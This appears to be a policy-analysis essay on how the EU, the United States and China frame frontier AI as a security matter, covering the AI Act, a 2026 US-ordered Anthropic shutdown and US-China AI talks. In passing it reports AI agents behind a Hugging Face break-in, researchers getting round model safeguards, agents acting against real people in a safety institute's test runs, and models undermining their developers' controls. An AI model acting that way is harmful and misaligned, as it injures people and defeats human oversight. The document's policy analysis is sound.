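The AI Act of 2024 partly answered Mügge's first question. Lawmakers excluded military uses and did not let them shape the rest of the Act, but they did include dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks. This brought more security concerns into regulation, although Mügge was writing about military competition, and most of the dangers the Act covers do not depend on having a rival. On his second question, the EU kept its own approach.

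Mügge finished his article in September 2022, before ChatGPT appeared and before economic security became a major theme in Brussels. In June 2023 the Commission proposed an economic security strategy to deal with dependence on foreign suppliers, attacks on infrastructure and the loss of sensitive technology. That October it listed AI among four technologies whose risks it wanted to assess first, together with member states. The Commission saw the danger here as rivalry and sought to address it through trade, investment and subsidies.

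*How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026) studies four such instruments, including the Chips Act, which supports chip production in Europe, and a law against foreign subsidies that distort competition. It finds that the Commission won over sceptical businesses by arguing that intervention would protect the single market, although subsidies had traditionally been seen as distorting it. This widened the Commission's role in a field close to the core of state power. But changes in the law lagged behind the language of security, and tight budgets and disagreements among member states kept the EU from matching American or Chinese spending.

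The Commission based that argument on the single market, as it had the AI Act, because that is where its powers lie. *Beyond sovereignty as authority* analyses EU documents on online platforms and chips and concludes that "digital sovereignty" names a broad economic, social and geopolitical project, rather than a pursuit of self-sufficiency or of sovereignty in the ordinary political sense. The phrase is vague enough to suit regulators, chipmakers and defence ministers. Virkkunen's job title combines technological sovereignty, security and democracy.

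### The American cut-off of June 2026

When the US government's order led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, European companies and researchers lost access. The EU's main ally was now the source of its insecurity, which made it harder to argue, as CEPA does, that Europe should align its technology policy with Washington's for the sake of security.

The Commission responded mostly in terms of trade and did not say that Washington had been wrong about the danger. Regnier said the Commission was assessing the practical effects on European users and that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners". He also said the episode further illustrated why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. According to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*, the Commission described powerful new models as important for cyber defence while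 acknowledging the cyber risks they pose.

National politicians were blunter in the reactions collected by Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, saw an escalation in the geopolitical battle over AI and said Europe could not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, accused Washington of subordinating AI to its own logic of power. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 French presidential election, warned that a country dependent on others could be disconnected overnight, and called for technological rearmament. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Fable 5 back.

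These politicians had less reason than the Commission to be careful, since none of them had to negotiate trade with Washington for the whole EU, and some were campaigning. Still, they used the rivalry framing, with the United States as the rival, as China is in American texts. Their fear resembles Beijing's more than Washington's, because they worried about losing access to technology rather than a lead in it.

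European researchers agreed that the shutdown was a warning but disagreed about the remedy, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted an "Airbus moment", a joint investment in models, chips and efficient computing like the one that created Europe's aircraft maker. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not build a competitor to Mythos or Fable 5. He wanted it to secure access through contracts tied to data centre investment and backed by credible trade threats. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argued that Europe needs several providers of its own because it cannot count on companies to keep releasing their model weights. Jonas Geiping, also in Tübingen, pointed out that Mistral had fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and the electricity to run them.

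Röttger's proposal is cheaper and quicker. But a contract with Anthropic would not have helped in June, because the company stopped the service on its own government's orders. His plan therefore depends on the trade threats, which only the EU as a whole could make credible. Kutyniok's plan would give more lasting protection if it worked, but member states have so far been unwilling to share the cost. Virkkunen has sided with Kutyniok. She told reporters in the autumn that the most important thing was to speed up work on European models so that the EU would not depend on Chinese and American ones.

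The same dependence weakens the AI Act. If the Commission recalled a leading American model, European hospitals and software companies would lose it, much as they did in June. The threat of a recall is more believable when comparable models are available.

### Who decides

The Commission proposes EU laws, which the Council of national ministers and the elected European Parliament must both approve. Most market laws need only a qualified majority in the Council, meaning at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so no single government can veto a measure like the AI Act. Decisions on foreign policy and defence usually need unanimity, which gives the Commission another reason to treat AI as a market matter.

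All of these bodies shaped the rules on frontier models. The Commission's first draft, in April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models. Parliament added some after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023, when the negotiations were almost finished, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding duties on such models and asked for codes of conduct instead. Mistral, founded in Paris that year, had lobbied against the duties. The compromise of December 2023 placed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on the most advanced, with a code of practice to fill in the details.

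Mistral tried again in July 2025, when its chief executive and dozens of other European business leaders asked the EU to postpone key parts of the Act for two years. The Omnibus later gave them much of what they wanted on high-risk systems but nothing on general-purpose models. By then Mistral had signed the Code of Practice. Mistral has had limited influence. It was greatest when three large governments adopted the company's position, but even they won only a compromise.

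Neoclassical realism predicted strict duties where foreign developers carry the burden and milder ones where European firms do. The Omnibus fits that prediction, because the high-risk rules burden thousands of European companies, while the duties on frontier models fall mostly on American and Chinese ones. The preamble's explanation also fits, because standards for high-risk systems were late, whereas the rules for models already had a code to support them. If the EU relaxed the systemic-risk duties as soon as a European company approached the frontier, the neoclassical realist explanation would be much more convincing.

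National governments have less say over enforcement. Each has a seat on the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which advises the Commission and comments on warnings from the scientific panel, but the Board cannot order the Commission to act against a model or to leave it alone. National governments keep their other powers, including export licensing. In 2023, after pressure from Washington, the Dutch government began to require licences for more of the advanced chipmaking machines that ASML exports.

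### No security framing, or a divided one

The AI Act, taken alone, does not appear to frame AI as a security matter. It names no rival state, gives no role to intelligence agencies and applies equally to providers from every country. The Commission has so far treated providers equally too, sending requests for information to both American and Chinese companies. Judged by whom they restrain, neither the law nor its enforcement so far reflects rivalry between states.

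The wider record looks different, because several bodies share the work.

| Danger | Who deals with it | Main powers | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or escape control | The Commission's AI Office | Information requests, evaluations, recalls, fines | Hazard, handled through regulation |
| Dependence on foreign chips and models | The Commission, with money from member states | Subsidies, trade and competition law | Rivalry |
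| Loss of sensitive technology | National governments, partly under common EU rules | Export licences, screening of foreign investment | Rivalry |
| Espionage, sabotage and military use | National security agencies and armed forces | National law, often secret | Varies by country |

The row on espionage and military use is the hardest to check, but France provides some evidence. In January 2025 the French government created INESIA, a national institute to evaluate AI, under the joint direction of the prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security and the economy ministry's department for business. INESIA coordinates existing bodies and has no power over model releases, but through it the French government has brought security officials into the evaluation of AI. In Brussels, meanwhile, the same government has supported market rules and tried to soften them. This suggests that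 the EU treats AI as a regulatory matter in large part because its powers are limited. However, this evidence comes from one country, and many member states have neither a frontier developer nor an agency able to test a model.

A reasonable counterargument is that the EU's lack of security powers cannot explain why it went so far. It could have written a weak law under Article 114, but it chose binding duties on catastrophic risk when the United States would not. A European belief in law as the proper answer to danger, which neoclassical realists would call strategic culture, may explain this choice better. So may the fact that the EU loses little by regulating other countries' companies.

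Under this division, the AI Office could evaluate a commercial model without knowing about a dangerous flaw that a national intelligence service has found and kept secret, either to protect its sources or to use the flaw itself. In the United States, the NSA has the same conflict of interest, but it also runs the tests. However, because the AI Office is not an intelligence agency, a company that sends it a Model Report has less reason to fear that officials will exploit the model's weaknesses.

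The Commission's next decisions will be better evidence of how the EU frames frontier AI than the language it uses. If it restricts a Chinese model for conduct that it tolerates in an American or European one, rivalry will have begun to influence how the AI Act is enforced. If member states created a joint testing body with staff from national intelligence services, they would be bringing product regulation and national security together, but so far they have not agreed to create one.

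## US-China talks on frontier AI

American and Chinese officials both treat frontier AI as a security matter, and in 2026 they began to negotiate over it. Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other about incidents, but nothing they announced limits what a company may build or release.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

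The two governments had held one earlier dialogue on AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, while the Chinese objected to American restrictions on Chinese technology.

In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither wanted a machine to launch its missiles and the statement included no inspections.

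The Geneva channel lapsed after Trump took office. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (mid-2026) attributes this mainly to the choice of delegates, who were generalists without technical skill or authority over frontier models. But Trump also dropped many of Biden's other initiatives, so he might have ended the channel even if the delegates had been engineers.

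### From Beijing to Washington

After the Beijing summit of May 2026, the Chinese government listed a new AI dialogue among the formal results, but the US government issued no matching statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads trade negotiations with China, instead told CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece republished by GCSP, a Geneva security institute. The September agreement did not include such a protocol.

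Bessent and his counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, held the first session before the presidents had formally announced the dialogue. The Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the session was part of the eighth round of trade talks, which took place in the United States in September.

The presidents' agreement followed on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit. According to *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, it provides for a dialogue to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents.

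Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House described similar terms but called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House also claimed both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry kept calling the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue". The difference matters little while American officials use "super intelligence" for all kinds of AI, but it could matter in a binding text. A negotiator could argue that the term literally means systems that far outperform people, and so covers no existing model.

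Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that they had run short of time in September and left the details for November. The account's post, which appears in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists three subjects for the next round. The two sides would define a "major risk" and grade risks by severity. They would settle which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if it fails to. They would also place AI in a wider framework in which China participates fully and other countries are heard.

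Bessent's list only partly overlapped with this. In a speech on 10 November, quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also wanted a channel for serious incidents, but added an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". In the quoted passages, he did not mention wider participation.

### Shenzhen and the November round

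Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the two governments again gave different accounts. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions from the same interview: "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

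The first version would rule out a drone that chooses and attacks its own targets, while the second would allow it if a person had ordered the operation. The Chinese account is vaguer than either. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but does not confirm a military agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observed on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

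Trump's remarks were hard to reconcile. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations and would create some joint safety mechanisms. He may have meant that he would accept a deal with Xi but not rules written by many countries.

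The November round of the dialogue was still planned after the leaders' meeting. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date as 27 November. Five days after the presidents met, the Chinese outlet Caixin published a commentary by Gilad Abiri with a caption that still described the round as set for November. A scheduled date does not show that the officials met, so no result can be credited to the round.

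### The expertise-authority gap

Asia Society argues that talks like these face a practical obstacle as well as distrust, which it calls the "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the skill to test frontier models and the power to act on the results belong to different people. Presidents can therefore open a channel, but they have no agency able to turn their agreement into a working process.

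On the American side, the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, has the most experience testing models across several kinds of risk. It works through voluntary agreements with companies and cannot stop them from releasing a model. It also has little political protection. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they carried out Trump's executive order.

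In China, the CnAISDA network leaves testing to its members. The foreign ministry can negotiate over principles but cannot direct the economic planners, the internet regulator or the armed forces. Asia Society suggests that some of the most important officials may rarely deal with the Americans directly. One is Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, who holds posts on the Party's national security and cyberspace commissions.

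The last column of the table is an inference from each body's powers.

| Role | United States | China | What they could commit to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | Bessent and the Treasury | He Lifeng | Further meetings and a channel for warnings |
| Testing models | CAISI and the Energy Department's laboratories | Members of CnAISDA, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Comparing test methods, but not blocking a release |
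| Controlling public AI services | No single agency | Cyberspace Administration | China could promise to suspend a service, but the United States has no equivalent regulator |
| Controlling exports | Commerce Department | Commerce Ministry | Licences for chips and models, if more powerful officials agree |
| Cyber operations and intelligence | NSA | Ministry of State Security and the armed forces | Limits on their own conduct, which the other side could hardly check |
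| Diplomacy | State Department | Foreign ministry | The wording of joint statements |

Equal partners are hard to find even among the organizations that test AI models, because CAISI is a government agency and China's CnAISDA is a network of institutions. One CnAISDA member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has been on an American trade blacklist since 2025, which would complicate its participation. Asia Society thinks the dialogue could push Beijing to give real authority to a smaller group of these institutions. It will watch whether the delegation includes Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute under the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

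The gap matters most for agreements that depend on measurement, such as a common threshold for a dangerous model. The Lima statement, by contrast, required no model tests. Testers without legal power can still cooperate when their governments trust each other. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also cannot block a release, has worked with its foreign counterparts. Asia Society's analysts accept that distrust remains fundamental and claim only that bureaucratic weakness can defeat a deal that both presidents want.

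Trump's June order could make talks harder. It gave the NSA, which already had technical skill, the authority to decide which models the government should examine. Few Chinese officials would show their models to an American spy agency, and Asia Society doubts that the NSA belongs in the early sessions.

According to the analysis, one to two years of work will probably produce several small arrangements rather than a treaty, and weapons of mass destruction are the most promising early subject. The Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a classified setting since April 2024, and neither government wants knowledge of such weapons to spread to third parties. Cyberattacks are a more delicate subject because American officials accuse China of hacking US infrastructure and stealing technology. The incident channel will still have to handle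 cyber incidents from the start.

### What a warning would have to contain

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 illustrates the problem that a channel between the two governments is supposed to solve. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says that in a similar case, if AI agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it was not attacking deliberately.

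A telephone line alone would not provide that assurance. The American government would first have to learn what had happened. In July, five days passed between Hugging Face's disclosure and OpenAI's announcement that its models were responsible. Bessent's staff would then have to reach He Lifeng's office, which would presumably consult China's security agencies. Those agencies would want evidence that no American official had directed the attack, such as the agents' recorded reasoning. The records might also reveal how the company trains its models, or a software flaw that the NSA wants to keep secret.

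Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in the same article, asks who would answer on each side and whether the agreement defines an "incident", which could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. GCSP proposes reporting within about 72 hours, as New York's law on frontier models requires. That is a long time for a government that thinks it is under attack, though it may suit a regulator investigating a fault.

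### The dangers on each list

Both governments name misuse by non-state actors and loss of human control as risks. Bessent spoke of terrorists and rogue actors in May, and China's commerce ministry cited the threat from "non-state actors" to justify its draft export controls in October. Xi's remarks about control in Shenzhen were close to Bessent's a week earlier. Neither man specified what would count as a loss of control, which is why the Chinese negotiators wanted to begin with definitions.

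GCSP overstates the common ground when it claims a broader agreement on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The Trump administration told its standards agency to drop misinformation from its guide to AI risk, so it is unlikely to negotiate over manipulation. Some of the article's American evidence comes from California and New York, which cannot make commitments to Beijing for the United States. Some of the Chinese evidence is a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote with a partner, and it does not bind other developers.

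Each side also lists dangers that the other does not. American officials worry about theft of their companies' technology and about "dangerous" Chinese models, which Bessent said hackers were using in cyberattacks. Chinese officials worry about foreign monopolies, losing access to chips, and AI content that threatens Party rule. Most of these are complaints about the other country, so putting them on a joint agenda would reopen the dispute over trade and technology.

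### Hazard talks under a rivalry

Framing AI as a hazard has helped the two governments agree on some things, because neither had to admit fault and both benefit from a warning channel. Neoclassical realists would have expected these agreements, since neither the channel nor a general promise of human control changes the balance of power.

Agreement becomes harder when a safety measure requires access to models. Chinese researchers argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, which officials in Washington can easily interpret as a request for American technology. Chatham House, a London policy institute, argues that China cannot accept outside inspection of model weights and training, and that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. It expects durable rules only after a crisis. The incidents of 2026 may have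 encouraged the talks, but they evidently fell short of such a crisis.

On 20 November Bessent said that competition had "nothing to do with" the agreement on military AI, but also that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The second claim treats a shared danger as a reason to compete. Bessent was in charge of cooperation on AI, but his department had also just helped to tighten the limits on China's access to chips. The Commerce Department issued the new rule on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

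Rivalry may have made the talks possible. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve discussions. If he is right, a Chinese model that overtook the American ones could end the talks, even though the hazards would be no smaller. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely any time soon.

### Casier's prediction

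Casier's theory predicts that technical cooperation will persist through a political conflict without softening it. Contacts between scientists fit this prediction well. Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University have joined Western researchers in signing statements on "red lines" for AI, and Asia Society describes active unofficial exchanges between American and Chinese safety researchers. Yet American officials, including those from CAISI, have not engaged seriously with the Chinese researchers.

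The official talks fit Casier's account less well. Casier expected leaders to hold rigid, hostile views while lower officials quietly carried on with business. But in Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport with a hug, and Trump called him a friend. The conflict came from trade and technology, where Casier expected cooperation to last, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new chip rule. Xi may have been warm for tactical reasons. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that Beijing attributed the latest restrictions to divisions within the American administration and wanted to preserve its relationship with the president.

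Part of the prediction has held, since the AI dialogue did not ease the dispute over chips and the dispute did not stop the presidents from discussing AI. But this evidence covers only two months. Because the dialogue began within the trade talks, it may also depend on the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027. The theory would gain real support if AI officials kept meeting after the truce collapsed. If one president cancelled the meetings, that would fit Casier's view that conflict spreads when leaders decide it should, and would also confirm that this cooperation had little independence.

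### The EU and the G7

The EU is not part of the US-China dialogue. Chatham House gives two reasons for the EU's weak position in AI diplomacy. The EU has few frontier companies, little chip manufacturing and limited talent, so critics say it regulates without having "skin in the game". And other countries have not widely copied the AI Act, whereas many copied the EU's earlier data protection rules.

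The EU has something to offer the negotiators. Its AI Office has the legal power over models that CAISI lacks, and its Code of Practice already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. If the US and China defined an "incident" differently from the EU, American and Chinese companies that sell models in Europe could have to write two sets of reports.

European governments also deal with Washington through the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies. The EU takes part in its meetings. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes a sharp change in the G7's language on AI. Its statements from 2016 to 2018 mostly welcomed the technology. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, the G7 began the Hiroshima AI Process and wrote a voluntary code that asked developers to test their models for biological threats and the ability to copy themselves. In 2024 its documents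 paired risks with benefits, and Pope Francis used its summit to call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

The leaders' Statement on AI for Prosperity, from their 2025 summit in Canada, does not contain the word "safety". That alone proves little, but Kraus also compared the content. The leaders worried about pressure on power grids and people missing out on the technology, but did not mention biological threats or deepfake fraud. Most of the statement concerns adoption, energy and new markets.

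Kraus considers Trump's return a major cause of the turn against binding AI rules, since his administration saw international rules as a burden on American companies and suspected that "safety" was a cover for left-wing policy. But France had already turned against binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, when it wanted to protect Mistral. Lobbying, competition with China and evidence that AI was profitable also pushed other governments away from binding rules.

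Trump and his G7 allies left these hazards out of their 2025 statement, but that did not rule out discussing them elsewhere. Fifteen months later, Trump agreed with Xi to set up a channel for AI incidents.

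## Arguments for and against treating frontier AI as a security matter

American, Chinese and European officials all treat some part of frontier AI as a security matter. Whether they should may depend on which of the two security framings is meant, since a reason to guard against dangerous models is not a reason to build them faster than China. Supporters argue that leaders and intelligence agencies can do things regulators cannot. Many critics accept that the models are dangerous but object to the secrecy, commercial motives or rivalry that security treatment can bring.

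### What security status can bring

*Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 publications on the "AI cold war", along with major policy documents. In this literature, supporters of treating AI as a security matter argue that it has both civilian and military uses, that it is harder to contain within borders than missiles are, and that armed forces are already investing in it. These premises are sound, but they do not show that all of AI is a security matter. Much ordinary software also has military uses, and security agencies cannot supervise a technology that people use everywhere. The argument is stronger for particular capabilities, such as finding unknown software flaws.

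A second argument is that the security label attracts attention and money. Leaders have little time and put threats to the state ahead of product standards, so anyone who wants them to act on a danger has reason to call it a security threat. Governments do this too. Jinghan Zeng, cited by He and Heeks, argues that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies and the public.

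In Washington, attention to AI risk has increased more than the capacity to address it. Ball (2026), in *What Should Be Done*, recalls a leaked draft executive order that had dismissed catastrophic risk from AI as a "purely speculative suspicion" seven months earlier. By June the same administration was restricting models, yet the government's testers at CAISI were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of that period. Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills may explain the increased attention better than framing AI as a security matter does.

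A stronger argument for treating frontier AI as a security matter is that some testing requires classified knowledge. Testers have to know how a weapon works to judge whether a model could help someone build it, and governments keep much of that knowledge secret. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer concludes that outside testers cannot replace government review because they lack the security clearances and the capacity. The Energy Department has shown that such reviews are possible by running classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

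However, a government can publish its rules while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that American export control officials have for decades published thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping their methods of assessment classified. A company could therefore learn whether it needed a licence without learning how officials would test its product.

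The last argument is that a dangerous model can spread within days while a law takes years, so a government needs powers it can use at once. Legislators who wrote the first state laws on frontier AI concede part of this. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them saying that AI's pace will probably "exceed the current speed of government action". They asked the companies to negotiate a pact on pacing that outsiders would verify.

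The June order against Anthropic shows that the US government can use security powers quickly, and perhaps with little checking first. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury Secretary, and the Commerce Department sent its letter after a 24-hour scramble. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked the finding, and Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the concern. There is no public evidence that the shutdown prevented an attack.

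### Decisions out of public view

De Mooy and Ball both accept that officials have good reason to examine frontier models, but they argue that secrecy removes a way to correct mistakes. Security officials tend to keep their rules secret, and companies, customers and the public can't properly challenge a decision without knowing the rule behind it.

De Mooy reports that about 100 organisations had approved access under the government's informal process in the summer of 2026, with no published criteria for choosing them. She calls this industrial policy without accountability, because a small company or a university cannot argue for access under criteria it has never seen. Ball thought that even the administration did not know what would satisfy it, and predicted that officials would refuse every general release until they had a standard. That forecast was too pessimistic, because the restrictions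 on both Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 ended before officials finished their framework in August. Fable 5 returned on 30 June, and GPT-5.6's restricted rollout lasted about two weeks.

The secrecy around US AI evaluation is well documented. Protect Democracy went to court to see the evaluation framework and received 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, calls the disclosure "very" partial. Civilian testers can be secretive too. CAISI said in May that it had completed about 40 evaluations, but the government did not say which models it had tested (Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*).

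Semafor's *View* offers a partial defence. It argues that nobody can yet certify a model as safe, so the framework's real use is to give the government a head start on new means of cyberattack and defence, which any government would want to keep private. This is a good reason to hide particular flaws, but not deadlines or the criteria for access. It also implies that the review may do little to assure the public that a model is safe.

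### Protectionism and commercial interests

Security claims are hard to check because the evidence is often secret, and they can justify favours that voters would otherwise question. Companies and officials can therefore use them to protect domestic firms, win public money or resist regulation. This criticism appears throughout the literature on the AI cold war, according to He and Heeks. Critics often cite Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive who chaired the National Security Commission on AI. They say he warned Washington about China while pursuing investments in Chinese AI.

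The literature that He and Heeks reviewed mostly shows who stood to gain from the security warnings, which does not make the warnings false. Their search for the phrase "AI cold war" may also have turned up too many of its critics, who have more reason to discuss the phrase than people who simply worry about China.

Companies want different things from the security argument. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules based on what models can do, according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). That request conflicts with the claim that large AI companies invoke national security to avoid all regulation, though a national law could also free these companies from stricter state laws.

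One way to detect protectionism is to check whether officials apply the same standard to domestic and foreign products, and to profitable and unprofitable trade. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices. If the concern is hidden flaws, the government should also test American open-weight models before using them.

The chip trade offers the opposite warning. A *New York Times* investigation, summarised by Lau and colleagues, found that the Commerce Department had approved chip sales to Chinese companies tied to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's armed forces. Such sales are hard to reconcile with the June order on Fable 5.

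### Safety as a race with a rival

Under the rivalry framing, each government treats the other's progress as a threat and speeds up in response, which leaves both with less time for safety. Critics cited in He and Heeks' review think this could end in war. They compare American fears of Chinese AI with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the Cold War, when officials greatly overestimated Soviet forces.

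The comparison was stronger when one article in the review counted 61 notable American models and 15 Chinese ones. China's best models now trail American ones by months, so the threat of losing the lead is less exaggerated than it was, although a small gap does not prove that second place would be disastrous.

Some harm from the framing has already occurred. He and Heeks cite research on the China Initiative, an American campaign against espionage, which found that Chinese-American scientists were afraid enough to consider leaving the country or giving up federal grants. War is still only a predicted harm. Security language has also not prevented all cooperation, since Trump and Xi agreed on an AI incident channel while competing over chips.

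A deeper objection is that a policy can improve one state's national security while making the world more dangerous. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that strict chip controls might leave only the United States and its allies with the most powerful models, at least for a time, and that these countries might turn this into a lasting advantage. The objection is that rivals seldom accept such dominance and may arm, form alliances, or act before the leader gets further ahead. China's drive to make its own chips fits this pattern, though it began well before the American controls of 2022.

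Supporters of an American lead reply that it allows time for safety work. Anthropic says it has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams. That is some evidence that a leading company will slow down, but six weeks is short, and nobody knows whether a government with a national lead would do the same.

The objection is much weaker against the hazard framing, because protecting a model's weights from theft or fixing flaws in hospital software can make other countries safer too.

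### Who sets the acceptable risk

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that the supposed AI race lowers safety standards. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found nuclear risk analysis. Starr distinguished the engineers' job of estimating how likely a technology is to cause harm from society's job of deciding how much harm to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of everyday life.

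Khlaaf and West argue that AI developers now both set the safety limits for their systems and show that the systems meet them, and that they set the limits badly. A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting, and it starts from a limit that someone else has set. Google DeepMind's framework instead uses a safety case to help set the limit. Other developers promise to avoid "large-scale catastrophe" without saying what that means or how likely a failure may be.

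Engineers express such limits as safety integrity levels, which state how often a protective system may fail when needed. The last column below, calculated separately, shows how many independent tests in a row a system must pass before a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below the upper limit. The formula is (1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, where p is the limit and n is the number of tests.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures when needed | Flawless tests required |
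|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1% to 10% | 29 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 |

Britain's AI Security Institute found that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one challenge. If the barrier around that test had been a protective system, its 8.2% failure rate would have put it at the lowest level. The figure is only illustrative, because the institute examined that challenge after noticing a problem.

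The scale also has limits for AI because it suits equipment that fails at random, such as a valve that sticks, whereas an attacker who finds a working jailbreak can use it repeatedly. Khlaaf and West insist that safety depends on the setting, which makes their method easier to apply to a targeting system than to a general-purpose model with millions of uses.

The paper shows that the limits developers set are vaguer than those used in established safety engineering, and that the public had little say in them. It does not measure how much riskier the resulting systems are, so its warning about American security remains a forecast. The paper also treats claims about models that undermine their developers' controls as speculative. The incidents of 2026 have since made that position hard to defend, but they strengthen the case for numerical limits.

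### Crowding out other harms

Governments have limited staff and attention. If security officials set the agenda, they will concentrate on attacks and catastrophes, so people who lose a job or are denied a loan because of an algorithm may get less help. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that CAISI concentrates largely on national security risks.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) found a similar narrowing in three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects advanced AI to threaten human survival, wants strict global control. The investor Marc Andreessen rejects regulation because he thinks technology solves problems. The Distributed AI Research Institute puts marginalised communities first and wants people to be able to refuse harmful systems. Comparing these texts can show what each group leaves out, but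 it can't show what a government that listens to one of them will neglect.

The American record is ambiguous on whether treating frontier AI as a security matter crowds out protections against discrimination. Trump revoked Biden's protections and attacked Colorado's anti-discrimination law, but he did so mainly to remove regulation, months before his own order on frontier models. Biden's order and the EU's AI Act both covered discrimination and catastrophic misuse, as does Senator Maria Cantwell's framework. MeriTalk reports that her framework would add human oversight of AI in employment, health care and credit, and a way for people to challenge decisions. Lawmakers can therefore avoid this crowding out by writing both kinds of protection into the same law.

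### The case for ordinary regulation

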